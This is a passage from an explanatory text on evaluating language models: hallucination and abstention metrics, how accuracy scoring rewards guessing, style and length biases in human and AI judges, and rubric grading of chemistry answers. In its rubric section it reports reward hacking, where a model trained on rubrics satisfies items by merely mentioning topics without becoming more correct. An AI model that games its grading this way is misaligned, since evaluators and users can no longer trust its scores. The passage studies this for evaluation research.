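Whether the larger models became "less reliable" depends on what "reliable" means. Someone who can easily check every answer would prefer the model that is right more often. In expert reactions collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll acknowledged that the larger, tuned models gave more correct answers and were steadier when the wording of a prompt changed, but were also more prone to serious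 errors that go unnoticed.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who studies AI and data, objected to some of the tasks. Anagrams and addition are especially hard for language models, and he doubted that many people use the models for either. This criticism applies much less to the science questions.

Haya Coll also pointed out that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, so the models were old by the time it appeared. When he tried the paper's example prompts by hand on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it did much better than GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues disagreed, and their universities' press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, claimed that the same problems persisted in o1 and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence was dozens of examples that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had gathered in a document and called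 anecdotal. Hand-picked prompts can show that a fault still occurs or that a model has overcome it in certain cases, but they can't show how common it is.

### Measuring what a model does when it doesn't know

The company Artificial Analysis built a larger test for this purpose in November 2025, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models have no web access and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

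Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the tested model would need to look up the value counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are

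accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer, so it can be high even for a model that knows a great deal. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

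Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. On 1,000 questions, it would get 160 right and give wrong answers to 26% of the other 840, or about 218. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it would get 390 right and about 494 wrong. The table adds two models for comparison, and its last column leaves out partial answers.

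| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right per 1,000 | Wrong per 1,000 | Share of ventured answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 160 | 218 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 390 | 494 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 390 | 390 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 360 | 307 | 54% |

About the same share of the answers given by Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 is correct, although GPT-5 has far more knowledge. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-5 gives 230 more right answers and 276 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on whether the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison illustrates how the measures work but doesn't show the effect of size within a family.

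Grok 4, from xAI, had the same accuracy as GPT-5 but gave about 100 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions, a difference that accuracy alone does not show.

### Larger and smaller siblings on the same test

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku belong to the same model family. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, reports a hallucination rate of 48% for Sonnet and 26% for Haiku (28% in another passage). Sonnet was therefore much more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

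This doesn't by itself make Sonnet's answers less trustworthy, because a model with higher accuracy has fewer questions left to get wrong. Writing A for accuracy and H for the hallucination rate, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is

c / i = [A / (1 − A)] / H

H is about 1.85 times as high for Sonnet as for Haiku, so A / (1 − A) must be higher by the same factor for Sonnet's answers to be as reliable. Haiku's accuracy is 16%, so Sonnet would need an accuracy of about 26% to match Haiku's reliability. Only three of the 36 models in the study scored above zero on the index. Sonnet was not one of them, so at most half of the answers it gave were right.

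A year earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that GPT-4o and o1-preview answered more of the benchmark's questions correctly than their smaller siblings, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini. Abstention varied with how the models had been trained to answer. The two o1 models, which reason before answering, declined more often than the two GPT-4o models. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know.

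Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in open models, whose sizes are public. Accuracy clearly rose with parameter count, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored higher on the index than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it had a relatively low hallucination rate of 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with only 9 billion parameters, also outscored some models of similar or larger size. Jackson and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on more than scale, which makes training the most likely cause of these differences.

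The figures are for hard questions and shouldn't be applied to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues had an automated system based on GPT-5 write questions from authoritative sources, then removed the questions that leading models answered too easily. All these models would be right more often on simpler questions. Using GPT-5 to write the questions may also have favoured OpenAI's models, though evidently not by enough to put GPT-5 ahead.

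### Results from October 2026

The best models have improved a great deal since November 2025, when the highest score on the AA-Omniscience index was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even on this harder set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, the highest of any model.

The leading models in the published results still differ in how readily they guess. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, which implies wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to only about 5% of questions. The model that knows more is again less reliable when it answers, with about 76% of Fable 5.1's attempted answers right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's.

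Carbon's sibling, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 4%, but its index is no higher than 46, which puts its accuracy below 50%. Carbon therefore has higher accuracy than Argon and a somewhat higher hallucination rate. Without parameter counts, we can't tell whether either difference comes from size.

This much progress makes it hard to argue that models must stop abstaining as they become more capable. Zhou and colleagues did find wrong answers replacing abstentions in the models of 2020 to 2023, but this looks like a result of how developers trained those models rather than a law of scaling.

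### How scoring encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), most of whom were at OpenAI, explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* why training might push models towards guessing. Their argument has two parts, one about pretraining and one about tests.

Pretraining data repeats grammatical patterns constantly but may include a stranger's birthday once or never, in which case the model can only produce something that looks like a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong. The bound applies to any learning method whose probabilities match the data overall, so adding parameters does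 not remove it.

Post-training could then teach the model to abstain, but ordinary tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

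p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, as in the AA-Omniscience index, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it, as students do in exams.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with two small OpenAI models of different generations. Under the usual instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Its accuracy was higher, but it was right on only 21% of the questions it answered, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. When the models were told that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%,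 slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

Under the new instructions, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions but gained less than 6 points of accuracy. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been right to abstain. Abstention also varies between runs. An earlier table in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports 22% accuracy and 52% abstention for the same model, while Kalai and colleagues measured 16.0% and 63.2%.

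A second experiment shows how accuracy scores can penalise a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost accuracy too. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. At zero, the models used a variant that picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

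Tests alone can't explain how much models guess, because developers facing the same public leaderboards have made different choices. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models abstained far more than GPT-5 did in the same year. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state how much an error would harm them, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may still guess in ordinary use. Yael Moros-Daval, who worked on the 2024 study, is developing a different remedy. In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025), she proposes estimating the model's confidence in each answer and substituting "I don't know" when it falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Her method would also account for a question's difficulty, so that users could at least rely on the model for easy questions.

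GPT-5-mini gained almost 6 points from a change of instructions alone, more than the gap between the two gpt-oss models on chemistry calculations. A score gap between models in the same family may therefore partly reflect how willing each is to guess. An evaluator can separate this from knowledge by testing both models twice, first with an instruction to guess, to measure what they know, and then with a stated penalty for wrong answers, to measure how well they recognise what they don't know.

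## Preference ratings: how style sways judges, and how to correct for it

Most requests to a language model, such as explaining a chemical reaction, have no answer key, so evaluators usually compare models' replies by preference ratings. The best-known source is the Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type any request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. Larger models in a family often rank above smaller ones there, but votes reflect the length, layout and tone of a reply as well as its content.

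### From votes to a rating

The Bradley-Terry model turns many votes into one number per model. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)

where σ is the same logistic function as in Smith and colleagues' formula for recall. The difference in strength is therefore the log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1 − p)). A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and because they share one scale, they also rank models that never met. Many leaderboards convert them to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

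If a larger model beats a smaller one from the same family in 64% of votes, its odds of winning are 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, its log-odds are 0.58, and its Elo lead is 100 points. The formula uses only the share of votes won, so the larger model could gain those 100 points by being right more often or by writing longer answers.

Ratings carry some information about accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared how several leaderboards ranked eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Their correlations with the Chatbot Arena were 0.68 and 0.65, so voters' preferences were an imprecise measure of accuracy.

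### Planted errors and confident tone

The crowd workers who rated ChatGPT's imitators highly in 2023 could not easily spot the faults in the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately put faults in the answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, and corrected the results by hand. Some answers contained factual errors, some contained language errors, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. A major factual error might be advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

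The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude-1. From the Elo ratings that Wu and Aji report, one can calculate how often each group would choose a factually correct answer over a flawed one:

| Correct answer against a 100-word answer with errors | Crowd | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, against several major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
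| Half the length, against several major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Half the length, against several minor errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
| Ungrammatical, against several major errors | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

The crowd workers only slightly preferred the correct answer when both answers were the same length, and they preferred the wrong answer when it was longer. GPT-4 was good at recognising major errors in polished prose but still ranked answers with those errors above answers with bad grammar. The graduates did better, but they judged only 200 pairs, so their figures are rough. Wu and Aji also left out questions that needed specialised knowledge. Crowd workers would probably find errors in chemistry even harder to spot than bad advice about coffee.

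Asking about accuracy separately helped GPT-4 much more than it helped the crowd. When GPT-4 rated accuracy alone, its implied preference for the correct but ungrammatical answer over the one with major errors rose from 37% to 78%. The crowd still rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors as almost equally accurate.

Tone can also hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The workers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked about 60 answers of each kind themselves. With refusals left out, the shares of answers marked as containing factual errors were:

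| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, which probably explains part of the difference in errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, so their marks are not a perfect standard. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain.

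In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from one group of workers with errors marked by another. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. The test included two Cohere models, with 6 and 52 billion parameters. The larger model averaged 3.59 out of 5 and the smaller 3.49. Workers marked factual errors in 5.0% of the larger model's answers and 6.9% of the smaller's, but with about 180 answers per model, chance could explain that difference. Because the workers miss most errors, their marks also can't settle which model is more accurate.

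### What AI judges reward

AI judges are cheaper than people and can read far more answers. Feuer and colleagues tested how specific changes to an answer affect the scores given by one such judge, GPT-4o-mini. They took the replies of an 8-billion-parameter model that had outranked a version of GPT-4 on an AI-judged benchmark, and altered all of them in one way at a time. Changing one important fact in each reply cut the model's score by 13%. Compressing the replies as far as possible cut it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%.

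Changing only one fact in a long reply could justify some leniency, and the judge had good reason to dislike sarcasm. But Feuer and colleagues asked four AI judges to score style, correctness and three other qualities as well as overall merit, and the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.88 with correctness.

They also showed that developers can raise a judged score without making a model larger or better informed. They applied preference optimisation, a form of post-training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One version's judged score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. The other two versions also rose in judged score and fell on the knowledge tests. One sibling's 20-point lead over another on such a benchmark could therefore come entirely from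 differences in post-training.

These judges are now old, and newer ones have lost some of their biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that the order of the answers, a serious problem in earlier studies, had almost no effect. But when the study paired plain prose with identical content in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and bullet lists, four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown. Only GPT-4o came close to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. With so few pairs, the human figure is hard to distinguish from no preference.

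More capable judges also resist padding better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards answers padded with a harmless stock phrase was 0.547 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. One MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. This conflicts with the negligible order effect in *Judging the Judges*, perhaps because the studies used different judges, questions and measures. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that letting a judge reason before giving its verdict made it more consistent under every bias tested, including bias towards wordy answers.

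Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only about 82%. When every judge favors bullet points, adding more judges with the same preference does not remove the bias.

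Evidence from scientific fields is thinner. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) gave AI judges complete scientific ideas in several styles, with the content held constant, and found that style influenced their evaluations. Proposing an idea differs from answering a chemistry question, but it is closer to specialised work than most of these tests. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports earlier work in which fake references swayed both human and AI judges. This bias may matter even more in technical subjects. Small models can already produce well-formed references to works that don't exist, so the bias could raise their ratings even if they know no more.

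### Removing style from the rating

In 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the correction, called style control. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a win for A = (β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>) + b × d

where d is the difference in length and formatting, and b is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, d is based on

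(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that proportions matter more than raw counts. Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and two of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

The regression can separate b from the models' strengths because the relative length of two models' answers varies from one request to the next. b goes up if the longer answer tends to win regardless of which model wrote it, while a model's β goes up if that model tends to win regardless of length. LMSYS also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times the next largest.

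In the invented example, the larger sibling won 64% of votes, or 0.58 in log-odds. If its longer and more heavily formatted answers account for 0.40 of that, a difference of 0.18 remains. Converting this back gives

1 / (1 + e^(−0.18)) ≈ 0.54

so the larger model would win about 54% of votes if the two answers matched in style. Its Elo lead would fall from 100 points to about 30.

The correction can also increase a lead. Suppose that the larger sibling wins only 52% of votes (log-odds of 0.08) while the smaller one gains 0.40 from its style. The adjusted difference is then 0.48, which corresponds to a win rate of 62%. Something like this happened when LMSYS applied style control to its leaderboard. The table gives each model's rank before and after the correction, for all requests and for a subset of hard ones:

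| Family | Larger sibling, all | Smaller sibling, all | Larger sibling, hard | Smaller sibling, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4o mini | 5 to 2 | 6 to 11 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 11 |
| Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini | 2 to 5 | 6 to 18 | 2 to 4 | 5 to 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash (August 2024 test versions) | 2 to 2 | 6 to 9 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 4 |

Correcting for length and formatting put the smaller model further behind its larger sibling in all three families, both overall and on hard requests. GPT-4o mini went from one place below GPT-4o to nine below. Most of its fall came from the formatting correction, while Grok-2 mini dropped nine places under either correction alone. If the larger models had gained only the kind of fluency that length and formatting measure, the corrections should have shrunk their leads.

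This is fairly weak evidence against the fluency-only hypothesis. Ranks exaggerate small differences in rating, because many models had similar ratings and at least five shared sixth place before the correction. The developers have not published these models' sizes, and the results date from 2024. Voters may also have preferred the larger models for qualities the correction did not measure, such as tone.

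LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to include the number of emoji and the emotional tone of each answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard with its own style control.

### Length control for an AI judge

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark with 805 instructions. An AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that asking a model for shorter or longer answers can change its score considerably. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

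Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For each model, they fit the judge's preferences to

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures how well the model does in general, and the instruction term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. Because tanh levels off, a difference of 1,000 words counts for little more than one of 500 if both are unusually large. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rate over all instructions.

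After the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, standard and detailed instructions. The benchmark's rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena rankings came from raw votes, which have their own length bias, so the higher correlation shows closer agreement with voters but not necessarily with the truth.

Within model families, the correction again widened some leads and narrowed others. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet from 25.6% to 34.9%, so Opus's lead grew from 3.4 to 5.5 points. In the Guanaco family, the 13-billion-parameter model led the 7-billion one by 3.5% to 2.9%, but its answers were about 30% longer, and the correction cut its lead from 0.6 points to 0.1. Such low scores make the Guanaco comparison a poor test of size, but it is an example of a lead that style could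 explain.

### When the correction removes too much or too little

A longer answer may be better because it contains more correct information. A chemist who explains why the usual shortcut fails for bisulfate will write more than one who only gives a pH, and a reader may learn more from it. If a larger model writes longer answers because it knows more, length control can remove part of its real advantage. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more accurate.

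Even after the correction, AlpacaEval's baseline model scored 41.9% when it answered concisely and 50% when it answered normally. The gap could be leftover length bias or useful content missing from the concise answers, and the regression can't separate the two. Length is also an unreliable sign of accuracy, since the ten best models in the test on molecular structures wrote longer answers when they were wrong.

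A randomised trial would give a clearer answer, and LMSYS proposed running one. An evaluator could have both models write answers at several set lengths, assigned at random, and have specialists check the content. The trial would show how much voters respond to length itself and whether the extra words contain correct information.

Style control also doesn't correct for errors that change neither length nor layout. If a model replaces the correct pH of 2.9 for acetic acid with 1.0, the length stays the same, so d is zero and the correction does nothing. The voter has to notice the mistake, and in Wu and Aji's data, crowd workers chose a fully correct answer over one of the same length with several major errors only 59% of the time.

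This makes an adjusted win rate difficult to interpret. Suppose voters choose the larger sibling's answer 59% of the time when only that answer is right, and pick at random otherwise. An adjusted win rate of 54% would then mean that the larger sibling alone was right on more than 40% of requests. But if voters were responding to a more assertive tone, the same 54% could occur with no difference in accuracy. The value of an adjusted win rate as evidence of accuracy therefore depends on whether the judges can recognise a wrong answer.

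### Judging fluency separately

Evaluators can also measure fluency separately from overall quality. In their study of AI-like writing, Anand and colleagues asked an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare pairs of texts on fluency (grammar, coherence and readability) and, separately, on relevance to the prompt. The judge saw each pair in both orders. Post-trained models beat their pretrained-only versions on fluency in 94% of comparisons and on relevance in 97%.

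The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to remove much of the recognisable AI style. In a small check, human readers rated the altered text half a point lower on fluency than ordinary post-trained text but the same on relevance, so people can notice a change in style without marking down the content. Neither score measured truth, so false text could have scored well on both.

The recognisable style hardly varied with model size. A commercial detector of AI-written text flagged between 97% and 99% of the output from all six post-trained Qwen2.5 models tested, which ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. If even the smallest model writes in this style, the style can't explain much of a larger model's lead. However, a detector that flags nearly everything can't rank the models by how well they write. Ranking them would require separate fluency scores for each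 size, which Anand and colleagues did not report because they pooled the judge's scores from five models.

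## Grading free-text answers for correctness alone

An evaluator who scores fluency separately must still check whether the content is right. A program can check a numerical answer such as a pH, but many chemistry questions ask for an explanation or a procedure, such as how to measure the acetic acid in vinegar by titration. A good answer tells the reader to dilute the vinegar by a known factor, add a few drops of an indicator dye, and then add sodium hydroxide solution of known strength until the dye changes colour. The volume of sodium hydroxide used gives the amount of acid. Good answers can vary in wording and detail, but a single wrong word can make an answer bad.

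### Overlap with a reference answer

The easiest method is to compare the wording of an answer with an expert's reference answer. BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures what share of the answer's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, and penalizes short answers. ROUGE, from summarization research, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer.

Suppose the reference answer is "The pH is about 2.9 because acetic acid is a weak acid". The wrong answer "The pH is about 1.0 because acetic acid is a strong acid" shares 10 of its 12 words and 7 of its 11 two-word phrases with the reference. The correct answer "Roughly 2.9, since little of it ionises" shares one of its seven words and none of its two-word phrases. BLEU would therefore rank the wrong answer far above the correct one, although any chemist would rank them the other way round.

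Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *ChemLLM* to chemistry benchmarks that used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference answer. They built a test of 4,100 multiple-choice questions instead. Overlap scores are even less suitable for comparing models in the same family. If the reference answers came from the largest model, the scores would favour whichever model writes most like it.

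### Checking an answer claim by claim

A better method splits the answer into single claims, rewords each to make sense alone, and checks it against a trusted source. The score is the share of claims the source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced this approach in *FActScore* (2023), which checked biographies against Wikipedia. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with web searches in a system called SAFE. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims, and in a sample of 100 disagreements the researchers sided with SAFE 76 times. The annotators were crowd workers, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to how often SAFE would agree with a chemist.

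Developers are still refining the method. *ElementCheck* (2026) works from the elements of each sentence, and *TriQua* (2026) tries to combine fine-grained checking with the context each claim came from.

Splitting an answer into claims already works well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in checking the claims and adding them up.

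Adding them up goes wrong when every claim counts equally. The long, polished answer on acetic acid might break into five claims:

- Acids release hydrogen ions in water. (True)
- A 0.10 M acid gives 0.10 M of hydrogen ions. (False for acetic acid)
- The pH is the negative logarithm of that concentration. (True)
- The negative logarithm of 0.10 is 1.0. (True)
- The pH is 1.0. (False)

An answer with three true claims out of five scores 60%, even if its conclusion is useless. Adding five true sentences about vinegar would raise the score to 80%. A model can also score 100% by making only one safe claim, so Wei and colleagues also scored answers on how many supported claims they contained.

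Splitting an answer into claims also discards the links between them. To make a solution of exact concentration, a chemist dissolves the solid in some of the water and then fills the flask to its mark. Each step is correct by itself, but doing them in reverse order gives the wrong volume. When grading a procedure, a grader therefore has to check the order of the steps as well as each step.

An evaluator can also give different parts of an answer different weights. Smith and colleagues did so when they checked references that models had recalled. The title and the identifier each had a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A match scored +1, a contradiction −1, and a field that the service could not confirm 0. Missing fields dropped out of the calculation. A reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier would score

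(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60

The distinction between contradicted and unconfirmed claims matters in specialised chemistry, because a true statement about an obscure compound may not appear in any source the checker can search. Counting unconfirmed claims as false would penalise the model in the family that states more obscure facts correctly.

### Rubrics and fatal errors

With a rubric, an expert decides in advance which points an answer must get right, and a grader checks for each one. This keeps attention on the content and makes the marks easier to reproduce. A rubric for the vinegar titration might have six points:

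| Point | Equal weights | Weights by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an indicator that changes colour above pH 8, such as phenolphthalein | 1 | 10 |
| Multiplies the result by the dilution factor | 1 | 10 |
| Rinses the burette with the sodium hydroxide solution | 1 | 2 |
| Repeats the titration until the readings agree | 1 | 2 |
| Swirls the flask during the titration | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the burette at eye level | 1 | 1 |

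Suppose one answer gets everything right except that it recommends methyl orange as the indicator. Methyl orange finishes changing colour at about pH 4.4. At that point, the fraction of acetic acid that the sodium hydroxide has neutralised is

K<sub>a</sub> / (K<sub>a</sub> + [H⁺]) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ / (1.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 4.0 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.31

so the reader would find less than a third of the acid. With equal weights, this answer still scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. A terse answer that covers only the first two points would give roughly the right result but score 33%.

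Weighting by consequence bases each point's weight on how far off the result would be if that point alone were wrong. A wrong indicator or a forgotten tenfold dilution ruins the measurement, whereas a wet burette might shift it by a few per cent. With the weights in the last column, the terse answer scores 20 out of 26 (77%) and the answer with methyl orange scores 16 out of 26 (62%).

Even 62% is too high for a procedure that can't work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a stronger remedy for medical rubrics. It groups related criteria into dimensions and gives each a "failure clause" that names a serious error, such as delaying urgent care. A dimension earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger the clause. Extra correct points can offset an ordinary deduction but can't restore a failed dimension, though good marks in other dimensions can still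 compensate. For the titration, an evaluator could give the whole answer zero for an unsuitable indicator. Scores would then vary more, because one wrong word could reduce an answer to zero, so the evaluator would need more questions for a stable average.

A rubric with poor weights can give a high score to an answer that gets the main point wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compares two rubrics for a memo that must recommend whether to freeze a project for review. The good rubric gives 5 points for the right recommendation with its reason, 3 for an important measurement and 1 for the filename. The bad one gives 5 points each for the filename, the measurement and clear headings, and 1 for the recommendation. A memo that gets only the recommendation wrong would score 44% on the good rubric and 94% on the bad one.

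Rubrics can also reward an answer merely for naming the right terms. If the first point in the titration rubric were "mentions a suitable indicator", the answer "use phenolphthalein or methyl orange" would earn it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in the rubrics it examined, 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward content for being present, and only 8.6% to items that penalise errors or other unwanted content.

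After the researchers trained a model to score well on such rubrics, it satisfied 58.4% of the items that require only a mention of a topic, up from 35.0%, but only 39.1% of the items that check correctness, up from 36.2%. Three AI judges that rated the answers without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on completeness and the original model's on everything else, including overall quality. A larger model in the same family could similarly gain many rubric points by covering more topics, with little gain in accuracy.

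*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists other faults in rubrics for medical tests. A rubric may count the same requirement twice, leave out something the question plainly asks for, or tell the grader to check a fact without supplying the correct value. In the last case, the grade depends on the grader's memory as well as the model's answer. The simplest safeguard is to put the correct value in the rubric, with a tolerance.

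### Blinded experts and planted errors

Specialists can recognise a sound method that the rubric's author did not foresee. For blinded grading, an evaluator removes the models' names, shuffles the answers, and has at least two specialists independently mark some of the same ones. An expert who has read thirty answers may well still recognise the larger model by its style, such as its headings, so blinding works better if the evaluator first puts all the answers into one plain format.

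Agreement between graders needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

where p<sub>o</sub> is how often two graders agree and p<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by luck. If both graders mark 80% of answers correct, they would agree on 68% by luck alone. Actual agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of only 0.38.

In their test with planted errors, Wu and Aji found a kappa of 0.08 between the crowd workers and the graduates, 0.09 between the graduates and GPT-4, and 0.51 between the two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people. The graduates were experts in English, not in the subjects of the questions, and they chose which answer was better overall. Specialists who mark single claims against a reference should agree more, but an evaluator ought to measure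 and report their agreement.

A more direct way to check a grader is to plant errors in answers that specialists have confirmed. The evaluator changes one thing in some of the answers and leaves the rest alone. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes several useful kinds of change, such as swapping one name for another, stating an expectation as fact, and adding outside information. In chemistry, the evaluator might swap phenolphthalein for methyl orange, or change "may form a precipitate" to "forms a precipitate". The unaltered answers show how often the grader reports errors that aren't there.

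The results also show how the grader distorts a comparison. If a model is right on a share A of questions, and the grader catches a share s of wrong answers but rejects a share f of right ones, then

measured score = (1 − s) + A(s − f)

If a grader accepts 60% of correct answers (s) and 10% of incorrect ones (f), a true accuracy gap of 20 percentage points between two models in the same family would appear as a gap of 10. Grader error that is the same for both models therefore makes the larger one's advantage look smaller than it is.

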